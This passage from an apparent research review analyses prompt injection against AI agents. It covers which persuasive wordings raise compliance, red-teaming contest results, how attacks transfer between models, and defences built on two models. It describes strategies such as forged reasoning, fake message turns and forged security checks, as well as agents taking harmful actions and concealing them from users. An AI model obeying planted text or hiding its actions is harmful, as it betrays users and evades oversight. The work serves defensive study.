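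The results apply only partly to prompt injection. An employee is entitled to set a deadline, but a stranger whose email the assistant reads is not. A model that kept track of who was speaking would take only the employee's deadline seriously. If it mistakes planted text for its user's words, as the role-confusion experiments suggest can happen, a planted deadline might work as well as a real one. Okamoto and colleagues did not test this. The models they tested only recommended a supplier and had no tools to place an order, and none was a Claude model or one of OpenAI's flagship GPT models.

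### Authority and urgency in other experiments

Extra words before an instruction can draw attention to it, whatever they mean, so *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) included nonsense text as a control. The researchers gave five open models pairs of harmless but contradictory instructions, such as to argue that remote work raises productivity and to argue that it lowers it. With no added phrase, the models usually tried to follow both instructions, and followed only the second 4% of the time. The researchers then put a short phrase before the second instruction, using 400 phrases in 13 categories, with an average length of eight words.

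Nonsense of similar length raised compliance from 4% to 26% (and from 2% to 42% on the two Qwen models), while meaningful phrases raised it to 47% on average. Comparing persuasive text only with no text would therefore have overstated the effect of the words' meaning by about a factor of two.

The table shows how often each model followed only the second instruction. A status claim presents the speaker as someone with power over the model, and an endorsement mentions support from someone important.

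| Model | Nonsense text | Status claim | Endorsement | Distress or urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 12.0% | 58.3% | 38.1% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 42.1% | 79.5% | 67.7% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 42.1% | 74.4% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 21.3% | 64.4% | 39.4% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 14.2% | 34.1% | 20.5% | 24.1% |

On all five models, status claims worked better than urgency, and urgency better than endorsements. "Authority" is therefore too broad a category, because it covers both status claims and endorsements. Phrases that reminded the model of a favour or offered one in return worked about as well as status claims, while appeals to what others do came second from last among the 13 categories.

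This is good evidence that the meaning of such phrases affects these models, but it doesn't show whether they would obey a stranger. Both instructions came from the same user in the same message, so the model had no other basis for choosing between them, and it was reasonable to use a claim of rank as a tie-breaker. Geng and colleagues also left out threats because these often make models refuse.

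Threats worked best in a test with a different format. *OI-Bench* (Liou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 3,000 multiple-choice questions, each with an added fifth option that was irrelevant to the question and urged the model to pick it. It counted an attack as successful whenever a previously correct answer became wrong, even if the model did not pick the fifth option. On average, threats turned 19.8% of correct answers wrong, compared with 13.6% for commands and various tricks, 12.7% for promised rewards and 9.2% for appeals to authority or expertise. Threats also worked best when the models had to select a tool instead of an answer, at 16.4%.

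The models differed more than these averages suggest:

| Model | Authority or expertise | Threats |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5 | 3.2% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.9% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 18.2% | 42.7% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at about 5–6% for every type of wording. Its overall accuracy rose when Liou and colleagues added the fifth option, so some of its lost answers were probably ordinary variation rather than obedience. GPT-5 resisted appeals to authority well but threats much less well. The most disruptive wording combined an order to ignore the question with a threat of a zero score for any other choice. If that threat were true, only the demanded option could earn a mark. The false claim about the task may therefore account for some of the compliance, as with the toner deadline.

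Unlike these two experiments, the one in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2026) placed the text in web pages for an agent to find. The researchers used copies of six popular websites, including Gmail and LinkedIn, and combined seven principles of persuasion from social psychology with five techniques for manipulating language models and 18 ordinary tasks. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a link or button that led to the attacker's site. Across six models and 3,780 runs, 948 attacks (25%) succeeded.

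Each principle appeared in 540 runs, so the published counts translate into success rates.

| Principle of persuasion | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Social proof (others have done this) | 172 | 32% |
| Consistency with earlier behaviour | 170 | 31% |
| Reciprocity | 134 | 25% |
| Authority | 130 | 24% |
| Scarcity or fear of missing out | 130 | 24% |
| Liking | 113 | 21% |
| Unity (shared identity) | 99 | 18% |

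Authority did slightly worse than average and exactly as well as scarcity, the principle closest to urgency. But Korgul and colleagues tested no neutral version, so authority may still have worked better than no persuasion at all. Results also differed by model, with authority the most successful principle against DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and social proof and consistency the most successful against GPT-5.

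Social proof was the most effective technique here but among the least effective for Geng and colleagues, so a ranking from one setting evidently may not hold in another. Details other than persuasion mattered more. On one email task, attacks using buttons succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash 66% of the time, compared with 9% for links. On a calendar task, changing at most a fifth of the text to refer to the user's request raised the average success rate from 3% to 19%.

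### The Arena competition's ranking

The largest collection of attacks ranked by strategy comes from the Arena competition, where Dziemian and colleagues used language models to describe and group the contestants' methods. They settled on 27 strategies and labelled every attempt with the ones it used. Three had the highest success rates:

| Strategy | Success rate | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the model's own reasoning | 4.3% | 13,878 |
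| Asking the model to suspend critical or safety-minded thought | 4.1% | 13,494 |
| Offering rewards or threatening punishment | 4.0% | 6,575 |

Only the third is social engineering in PIAtlas's sense of the term. Imitated reasoning is structural spoofing, and its success is consistent with the finding that models mistake text for their own reasoning when it is written in a similar style.

The differences are small. Even the best strategy succeeded only about a third more often than the 3.2% rate for all attempts in the contest. The ranking also doesn't isolate the effect of wording. An attempt used about four strategies on average, and a success counted towards all of them. Contestants chose which strategies to use, and some repeated a favourite many times, so a strategy could rank highly because skilled contestants liked it or because it was used in easy scenarios. Most scenarios also required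 the agent to hide what it had done, so a strategy might have scored well by helping with concealment.

The ranking of strategies changed when Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on other models. The highest success rates, about 30%, came from supplying the text of the harmful tool call, imitating special syntax, and inserting fake messages from the user or assistant, compared with 27% for imitated reasoning. At least the special syntax and the fake messages imitate format, and both did better than the strategies based on persuasion in prose. However, the selection contained more attacks from the weaker models, and every attack in it had already worked once.

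### Unverifiable claims of authorisation

A model that resists injected text may still believe false claims of permission. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, since succeeded by Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports that the model resisted indirect prompt injection better than Mythos 5 did but accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more often. It also cooperated with more misuse, although it did better on the automated behavioural audit as a whole.

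These results are compatible. In the audit, another model talks to Mythos 5.1, and a model grades Mythos 5.1's behaviour. A claim of authorisation in such a conversation usually comes from someone the model has reason to listen to, and it may be true. If a user says that a company has approved a security test, the model may refuse an honest customer or help a dishonest one, and it can't tell from the conversation which the user is. An injected claim should be easier to dismiss, because a stranger's web page has no authority to grant permission.

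A model that readily accepts claims of permission could still be more likely to follow injected instructions if it mistakes the planted text for the user's. But the finding does not measure how often this happens or show that planted claims of authority work well against Mythos 5.1.

Developers can reduce the problem by verifying authority outside the prompt, which Damianakis and Psounis list as a defence against social engineering. For example, the software could look for an approval in a database that the sender of an email cannot edit, and refuse the action if it finds none. Confident wording would then not affect whether the action goes ahead, even if the model were no better at judging honesty.

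### How large the effect is

For older, smaller and open models, persuasive wording can change compliance by tens of percentage points. Geng and colleagues have the best-controlled figures, with compliance 20 to 46 points higher for status claims than for nonsense text, but they tested a user's instructions, not planted text. For planted text, Rashidi's 35-point gap is a rough estimate from one old model and mixes authority with urgency and format. Claude Haiku 4.5 shows little sign of the effect in OI-Bench. None of these experiments included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so how much wording matters to the newest models is unknown. Attacks on these two models have low overall success rates, so wording is unlikely to change the rates by many percentage points, but one wording could still succeed several times as often as another.

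Appeals to authority are not consistently more effective than other kinds of persuasion. Urgent wording works better than appeals to authority in some experiments and worse in others. Models probably respond to many kinds of reason, and the most effective kind seems to depend on the model, the task and whether the claim fits the situation.

A factorial experiment could separate the effects. Researchers would take one planted request and write versions with and without a claim of authority in prose, with and without official format, and with and without urgency. This gives eight combinations. Each would appear in the same scenarios, at the same position and at about the same length, with irrelevant text filling the gaps. The researchers could then fit

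log-odds of success = s + a·A + f·F + u·U

Here A, F and U are 1 if the text contains authority, format or urgency and 0 otherwise, and s accounts for some scenarios being easier than others. The fitted values a, f and u measure what each kind of wording adds. Extra terms could show whether two kinds work better together. Each kind would need many phrasings, because Geng and colleagues found large differences between phrases in the same category.

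The number of attempts is the main obstacle with current models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

attempts with each wording. For rates of 25% and 60%, as Rashidi calculated, n is only 28. If a better model obeys neutral text 1% of the time and authoritative text 2% of the time, n is about 2,300, and more if the attempts share a small number of scenarios.

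The researchers should also test every version in a real user's message, as in the test of whether models track the source of a command. If authoritative wording raises obedience to planted text but not to the user, it is probably making the planted text seem more authoritative than it is. If it raises both, the wording is persuasive whatever its source, and better tracking of sources would remove only part of the effect.

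## Whether attacks on one model work on others

An outsider who plants text on a web page usually can't tell which model will read it. An attack that works on only one model threatens only the agents that run on it, but if the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on other models, one page can hijack agents from several companies. Transfer would also let an attacker practise on a free model at home, where no company can see the failed attempts, and it affects how much a user gains by switching suppliers or using several at once.

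### The Arena competition

The most detailed evidence comes from the Arena competition. Over three weeks in late 2025, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues wrote 41 scenarios: 18 for agents with tools such as email or shopping, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The published success rates exclude four scenarios used as a pilot.

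Contestants controlled one fixed spot in one outside source, such as the body of an email, and the agent then had a single turn to act. They could see the conversation, the target action and which tools the agent had already used, but not the tools' full definitions. They did not know which model they were attacking, because the contest site gave each person a different set of false names for the models. Gray Swan asked suppliers to switch off any extra filters, so the results are for the models alone.

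In most scenarios, the agent also had to hide what it had done. Users tend to look only at an agent's final message, so an agent that admits there to sending off a file gives its user a chance to react. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model usually scored the final message on criteria such as whether it revealed the attack.

The concealment rule makes the published rates lower than the rates at which agents took the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts and passed the concealment check on its message in about 53% of those, which gives an overall rate of 8.5%, the highest in the contest. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest overall rate, 0.5%. It passed the concealment check in 24% of the cases where it took the action, so it must have taken the action in about 2% of attempts.

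Between these extremes, attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% on Kimi K2. Newer models have since replaced those in the contest, so the rates are now mainly useful for comparing models of the same period. Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly constant pace on every model, with no sign that contestants were running out of them.

One of the 13, SecAlign 70B, is a Meta model trained with the SecAlign method specifically to resist prompt injection. It did worse than the general-purpose Claude and GPT models. For later testing, Dziemian and colleagues kept up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. They kept 217 against SecAlign 70B, 163 against GPT-5 and 44 against Claude Opus 4.5, even though SecAlign 70B faced fewer scenarios because it cannot read images. The contest did not include the same model without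 SecAlign training, so its results don't show how much that training helped.

### Rerunning the successful attacks

Dziemian and colleagues reran the 2,679 selected attacks on all 13 models, but used attacks that required images only on models that can read them. They also added Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 that does not reason before it answers. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. These rates are far higher than in the contest because every selected attack had already worked at least once.

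The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten:

| Model originally beaten | Attacks rerun | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | at least 12% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | above 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

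Attacks that beat a resistant model usually worked on weaker ones, but rarely the other way around. The 2.5% for Opus is about 67 successes. At least 40 of those came from attacks that had already beaten Opus or Sonnet, so attacks on the other 11 models worked on Opus only about 1% of the time.

An attacker who practised on Qwen3 VL, which anyone can download, would therefore have learned little that worked on Opus 4.5, but could have done well against the weaker commercial models. An attack that beat Opus had roughly an even chance or better of working on any other given model, in the same scenario and without the supplier's filters. Dziemian (2026) therefore goes too far in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* by saying that an attacker who cracks the most robust model will "likely crack everything". Attacks that beat Opus were also hard to find, as only about 60 of 12,000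 attempts succeeded.

### What the asymmetry means

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on resistant models exploit fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on weak models often rely on simpler strategies. But the same pattern would appear if attacks differed only in strength. Suppose each attack has a strength a, each model has a resistance m, and

the attack succeeds if a > m

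If models share one weakness and differ only in how well they resist attacks, every attack that works on the most resistant model also works on the others, while many attacks that work on the least resistant model fail on the rest. This asymmetry therefore doesn't show that there are two kinds of weakness.

The results suggest that models share some weaknesses. Attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded on Kimi K2 with reasoning at least 44% of the time, compared with 30% for the whole selection. If the models' weaknesses were unrelated, the attacks from Opus would have done no better than the rest. The 44% figure may understate how well they transferred, because attacks don't work reliably even on the same model. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the Claude and GPT models where they had first worked, they succeeded at least half the time, so some of the failures on other models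 are probably due to chance.

With only 44 attacks that worked on Opus, a rate of 44% is uncertain by about 15 percentage points in either direction. Contestants beat Opus in only 13 of 37 scenarios, and those scenarios may be easy to attack on any model. The attacks on Qwen3 VL probably include many from scenarios in which nobody beat Opus. A fairer comparison would use attacks on both models from the same scenarios.

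The contest also recorded which model an attack succeeded against, but not which model it was developed on. Contestants could switch between models, so someone might have refined a text on Gemini and then used it successfully on Opus. That text would count as an attack on Opus, even though it had been developed to work on Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues warn that such reuse may inflate the transfer rates. The effect could be large, because 50 of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity.

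### Near-identical attacks

Dziemian and colleagues also looked for attacks that worked in several scenarios with only small changes. They used software that represents each text as a list of numbers, linked successful attacks with very similar lists, and kept the groups that covered at least three scenarios. There were five:

| Group | Attacks | Scenarios | Models | Average similarity (1 = identical) |
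|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 21 | 9 | 0.920 |
| 2 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 0.829 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 | 6 | 0.833 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0.991 |
| 5 | 19 | 3 | 9 | 0.845 |

The largest group shows that one text can work in many situations and on models from different companies. It doesn't show that the text worked on all nine models in all 21 scenarios, because 63 attacks can cover at most a third of those 189 combinations. The groups also leave out failed attempts, so they don't show how often the attacks succeed.

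One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group, and each of the next three groups also had a single author. These four groups therefore show contestants reusing a text that worked, not different people independently finding the same weakness. Nine people contributed to the fifth group, but they may all have known the same published technique. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary from CAISI, the US government centre that helped analyse the data, presents a shared weakness in following instructions only as a possible explanation for such attacks.

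### Earlier and later contests

Gray Swan had found the same asymmetry in a larger contest in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Contestants could talk to the agent directly or plant text for it to read, and an attack could succeed even if the agent did not hide what it had done. Planted text succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. The 27.1% is not comparable with the Arena competition's rates because the models, scenarios and rules were different.

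Zou and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models and found that those that had beaten resistant models transferred best. Attacks also transferred well between models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. One attack text, changed only to name a different harmful task, worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33% each on Llama 3.3 70B and Cohere's Command-R. Zou and colleagues warn of "correlated failures", in which one attack breaks systems from several suppliers. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on Gray Swan's contests, Zou says 15–50% of attacks transfer to other models.

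The second contest supports the first, since it used different models and scenarios. But both ran on the same platform and let participants reuse attacks from one model on another, so they share that source of bias.

In March 2026, Dziemian wrote that Gray Swan planned to update the Arena every quarter through further contests with new scenarios and the latest models. GPT-6 Astra failed 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts on a benchmark of attacks from Gray Swan's contests in early 2026. Contestants wrote those attacks months before OpenAI released Astra, so some attacks still transfer to a newer and much more resistant model.

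### Attacks that fail on other models

Other experiments found much less transfer. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, a June 2026 study from ETH Zurich, used a program that swaps tokens in an attack to make a particular model more likely to obey it. The researchers ran the program on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, selected 20 AgentDojo cases in which the modified attack worked, and tried the same texts on seven other models. Some texts were optimized for a single task and others to work on many tasks.

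| Model | Text made for one task | Text made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the original target | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The attacks kept roughly a third to three quarters of their success rate on other Qwen models, even one almost 60 times as large, but nearly always failed on models outside the Qwen family. These results agree with those of the Arena competition on the main point, that attacks that work on a weak open model seldom work on the strongest commercial ones.

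The two studies' results differ more for weaker models from other developers, where the Arena attacks on Qwen3 VL often worked. This is probably because contestants wrote mostly in words and formats that many models recognize, whereas the ETH program produced strings of largely meaningless tokens that suited one model. The ETH researchers also used only one source model, and they note that searching across several at once might produce attacks that transfer better.

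When the researchers had a language model write attacks in ordinary prose and revise them directly against GPT-5, about 4.5% of attempts succeeded. Given four attempts per case, the better of two versions of this method succeeded at least once in 30% of cases. Blunt attempts to override the user's request were enough for Qwen3-4B, but these mostly failed on GPT-5, which was more vulnerable to text that looked like a normal part of the task. Poor transfer from open models does not prevent attacks on a commercial model, because anyone can pay to query it, but it does make them more expensive and easier to notice.

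General strategies transfer better than fixed texts. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Against Agent*, tested PIMiner, an automated attacker from Pennsylvania State University, on models it had not practised on. It wrote new text for each case and had up to ten attempts.

| Unseen model | Success on Arena scenarios | Success on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.0% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.2% | 86.7% |
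| GPT-5.1 | 61.9% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8% | 3.3% |

On AgentDojo, PIMiner also succeeded against DeepSeek V4 Pro, another unseen model, in 93.3% of cases. These rates overstate how well attacks transfer, because PIMiner could learn from its failures on the new model. It had also practised on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are closely related to two models in the table. That practice helped little against Claude Opus 4.5, where PIMiner succeeded in one of 21 Arena cases and one of 30 AgentDojo cases.

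*CounterSteer* (2026) measures transfer more cleanly for fixed text written by people. In one contest, teams could send emails to two different models behind the same defence, and some sent the same email to both. An email that had succeeded against one model also worked on the other in 44 of 307 cases, or 14.3%. In a separate rerun of contest attacks on two unrelated open models, nearly all the successes came from texts that imitated conversation turns or tool calls.

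All of these experiments used models that are no longer the best. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, tested newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In a public contest, people had tried to talk a payment agent into sending money to someone its rules did not allow. Uchibeke replayed 2,809 of these attacks on 14 models from eight developers. The attackers spoke to the agent directly, so this was not indirect injection. With the full conversations, 73 attacks beat at least one model:

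| Models beaten | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 33 | 28 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Uchibeke describes this as weak transfer, and no attack came close to beating every model. But more than half of the 73 attacks beat more than one. From these counts, an attack that beat one model had about a 9.5% chance of beating any other given model. The average attack had about a 0.35% chance against any given model, so an attack that had beaten one model was about 27 times as likely as average to beat another. Most of this comes from a single technique, forging the result of a security check, which people used in only eight contest sessions. The 9.5% could therefore be quite different with another set of attacks.

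### Whether family or capability predicts resistance

It is unclear from the contest whether more capable models are harder to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues compared the models' contest results with their scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The correlation between capability and attack success was r = −0.31, where −1 would mean that attack success falls in a straight line as capability rises and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The result was not statistically significant (p = 0.3). With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.74 and +0.29, a range that includes both no linear relationship and a fairly strong one.

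Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training affect its resistance to attacks more than its capability does. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often on Gemini. The attack success rate was 1.3% or below for all three Claude models, and it was lower for the more capable ones.

In October 2026, *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues) tested a wider range of models. The agents typed commands one at a time on a simulated computer to complete jobs such as fixing a program or setting up a server. The researchers combined 40 of these jobs with 56 attacks, hidden in places such as files, file names and command output. They ran 19 models a total of 41,824 times, including 26,220 runs without any defence. In the undefended runs, the attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, with rates for individual models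 ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%.

Capability was again a weak guide, with a correlation of −0.28 between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. But models from one family also differed a great deal:

| Family | Attack success rates |
|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-5 Nano 8.4%, GPT-5.4 12.6%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 16.8%, GPT-5 26.3%, GPT-4o-mini 33.8% |
| Claude | Sonnet 4.6 3.2%, Haiku 4.5 8.4%, Claude 3 Haiku 18.5% |
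| Gemini | 2.5 Flash-Lite 17.6%, 3 Flash Preview 20.2%, 2.5 Flash 23.2%, 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview 41.9% |
| Qwen | Qwen3-4B 10.4%, Qwen2.5-14B 20.9%, Qwen2.5-32B 25.7% |
| Gemma | 27B 13.8%, 12B 18.7% |
| Llama | 3.1 8B 22.0%, 3.2 3B 29.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks better here than it should, because a spending limit cut many of its runs short. GPT-5 did badly because it often treated planted instructions as a necessary step in the user's job and carried them out. It still finished the user's job in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who checked only whether the work was done would rarely have noticed the attack.

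In a rough test using the published rates, grouping the 19 models into their six families accounts for 33% of the variance in attack success. Random groups of the same sizes would account for 28% on average, so knowing a model's family hardly helps predict its resistance in INFUSE. One reason may be that the families mix old, new, large and small models, whereas the Arena competition compared models of about the same age.

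How well a developer's models resist attacks can also change quickly. In the Arena rerun, attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% of the time and on Gemini 3 Pro 16%. The comparison is somewhat biased against the older model, because the selection included 344 attacks that had already worked on it. But even if all 344 had worked again, the rest would have succeeded about 37% of the time. In Uchibeke's test, the forged security check worked on both GPT-5.6 models but not on GPT-6 Astra, although a filter in front of Astra blocked some of the contest's attacks before they reached the model. The forged check failed on both Gemini models and all three Claude models.

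A developer's reputation is therefore a poor substitute for testing the exact model, and even a test result may not hold in different agent software. Nguyen and colleagues replayed attacks that had worked in their own simple agent, using the same models in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Only 22.4% worked again. Some would have failed on a second try in any software, but the figure is low enough to suggest that the software matters too.

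### Whether changing or mixing suppliers helps

Uchibeke points out that switching to another model will often stop a particular known attack but gives no general protection, because other attacks will work on the new model. How much a switch helps also depends on its direction. In the Arena competition, a user who moved from Qwen3 VL to Claude Opus 4.5 would have escaped essentially all the known attacks on Qwen, while a user who moved the other way would have remained exposed to many of the attacks on Opus and become exposed to many more.

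Using two suppliers at once can mean that both models must agree before anything happens. The attacker then has to fool both, and the chance of that is

P(both fooled) = P(first fooled) × P(second fooled, given that the first was)

Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2. If the two models' failures were unrelated, an attack would fool both about 0.024% of the time, or once in 4,200 attempts. But attacks that beat Opus worked on other models 44–81% of the time. At those rates, an attack would fool both models 0.22–0.41% of the time, or once in about 250 to 450 attempts. The second model would stop about 19–56% of the attacks that got past Opus, compared with 95% if the failures were unrelated.

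These figures hold only if both models read the planted text and do the same job. A second model that saw only the user's request and the proposed action would be harder to fool, because the attacker could not address it directly. A company could get this benefit with two copies of the same model, since it comes from what the second model reads.

A company might give some employees an agent from one supplier and the rest an agent from another. This makes it less likely that one attack hijacks every agent at once, which helps if the company mainly fears that all work will stop. It does not lower the average number of agents hijacked unless the second model is more resistant than the first.

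If all the agents can reach the same confidential files, the attacker needs only one of them. The chance that an attack sent to both kinds of agent succeeds at least once is

P(at least one fooled) = P(first fooled) + P(second fooled) − P(both fooled)

For Opus and Kimi, this comes to about 5%, ten times the rate for Opus alone. A company in that position would be safer giving everyone the more resistant model and limiting which files each agent can open.

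## Whether common training explains the shared weakness

Adding a model from a second supplier gives the most protection if the two models fail for different reasons. But developers train their models in similar ways, first on huge amounts of web text and then to follow instructions, so attacks may transfer from one model to another because they exploit something that every model has learned. Similar training could cause shared weaknesses in several ways, which would lead to different patterns of transfer. In the table, a representation is the pattern of activations with which a model encodes a piece of text.

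| What the models share | Why they might share weaknesses | What should transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | They learn the same links between kinds of request and kinds of answer | Natural-sounding attacks, between any models that learned from much the same text |
| Post-training for obedience and helpfulness | They learn the same habit of acting on whatever looks like an instruction | Attacks that appeal to this habit, even if the pretraining text differed |
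| Another model's answers as training data (distillation) | The student picks up its teacher's habits | Attacks on teacher and student, even if different companies developed them |
| A base model | Fine-tuning leaves most of the network as it was | Almost everything, including meaningless strings made for one network |
| Similar representations, reached independently | Different training leads to similar ways of encoding text | Attacks between models with similar representations, whatever their history |

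Several of these explanations can be true at once. For instance, many models could share role confusion because post-training teaches all of them to recognise speakers partly by style.

Attacks could also transfer without these routes, because some attacks are stronger or some tasks are easier to hijack. Korgul and colleagues tested web agents and found that on tasks where an injection had hijacked GPT-5, other models were also hijacked 82.5% of the time on average, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 was hijacked 90% of the time. On tasks where DeepSeek-R1 had been hijacked, the average was only 39.1%. GPT-5 and Claude come from different companies, so this pattern seems to depend more on how resistant each model is than on shared origins. The Arena competition's results show the same asymmetry. High transfer between two models is therefore weak evidence about their training unless the test also accounts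 for the strength of the attacks.

### Overlapping text and overlapping tasks

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, distinguish two kinds of jailbreak prompt. Let q(x) be the probability of a prompt x among all prompts that lead to harmful answers in natural text, and let p₁(x), p₂(x) and so on be the same probability according to each model. A prompt is data-specific if q(x) is high. Models that have learned from much the same text should roughly agree about it:

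q(x) ≈ p₁(x) ≈ p₂(x) ≈ …

A prompt is model-specific if p₁(x) is much higher than both q(x) and p₂(x), meaning that the prompt exploits a quirk of one model. A string of meaningless tokens that a program optimised against one network would usually be model-specific. An ordinary rewording that safety training happened to miss would be data-specific.

Hu and colleagues made attacks for Llama 3 8B and tried them on five other models. Natural-sounding prompts transferred much better than optimised strings or random alterations of the request. Similarly, the Arena contestants' attacks transferred better than the ETH Zurich program's token strings. However, two of the five models were versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. Hu and colleagues also assumed that overlapping training text explains the transfer, and did not test this by varying the overlap. All five models had learned to follow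 instructions in natural language, which could explain the result equally well.

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small image and language models on data sets that shared anywhere from none to all of their examples. With a few exceptions, the more data two models shared, the more similar their representations became. In another experiment, both models saw identical images but learned to label different features, such as shape, digit or colour. Their representations were more similar when their labelling tasks were more alike.

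Li and colleagues compared the effects by calculating how much information the degree of overlap gives about similarity between models. The figure was 0.360 for shared data, 0.566 for shared tasks and 0.747 when both increased together. The ranking is rough because the task experiment used a different data set. Still, the results suggest that training on the same tasks can make models more similar even when the data is held constant, which makes post-training at least as plausible a source of similarity as pretraining. The experiments did not test whether attacks transferred between models.

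### Similarity as a predictor of transfer

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) linked similarity between models to the transfer of jailbreaks from one model to another. They studied 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They first titled the paper *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* and later changed the title to *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*.

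To measure similarity, they gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its activations about four fifths of the way through the network. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that the model encoded most similarly. If G₁ and G₂ are the sets of all such links in two models, then

similarity = |G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|

The measure is the number of links both models have, divided by the number at least one has. The prompts were harmless, so the measure doesn't simply reflect how the models refuse.

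The researchers then ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model, ten times each, and had another model score how harmful and helpful each answer was. They used a prompt's average score on one model to measure its strength there, then tested how well that strength predicted whether the prompt could break a second model in at least one of ten tries. The prediction was never poor for very similar pairs of models but ranged from poor to good for dissimilar pairs, so similarity seems to be sufficient for transfer but not necessary. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. But similar models often belong to the same family and share data, vocabulary and post-training, any of which might be the real cause of the transfer.

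Angell and colleagues therefore deliberately changed similarity by distillation. They trained a student model on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, adding the student's own refusals to preserve its ability to refuse. They used three teacher-student pairs, each drawn from two different model families, and similarity rose in all three. For example, it rose from 0.28 to 0.42 when Qwen 2.5 14B was trained on answers from Gemma 2 27B. Jailbreaks that were strong against the student then worked better on the teacher, although the student's training data contained none of the teacher's answers to harmful requests.

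This is good evidence that learning from another model's ordinary answers can make two models vulnerable to the same attacks. It is weaker evidence that similar representations are the reason, because distillation also changes a student's style and habits. Not every property of a teacher passes to its students, either. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested teachers with a hidden rule to refuse whenever a trigger appeared. Students acquired this rule only weakly when they learned from the teacher's text, and more strongly when they learned from its full output probabilities. Every method in the study passed on knowledge of a benchmark.

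Other results contradict a simple link between similarity and transfer. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) compared models using optimised strings. Within a family, more similar pairs had much more transfer (rank correlation +0.91). Between families, the case that matters most to someone choosing a second supplier, more similar pairs had somewhat less transfer (−0.34). Three other measures of similarity showed the same reversal.

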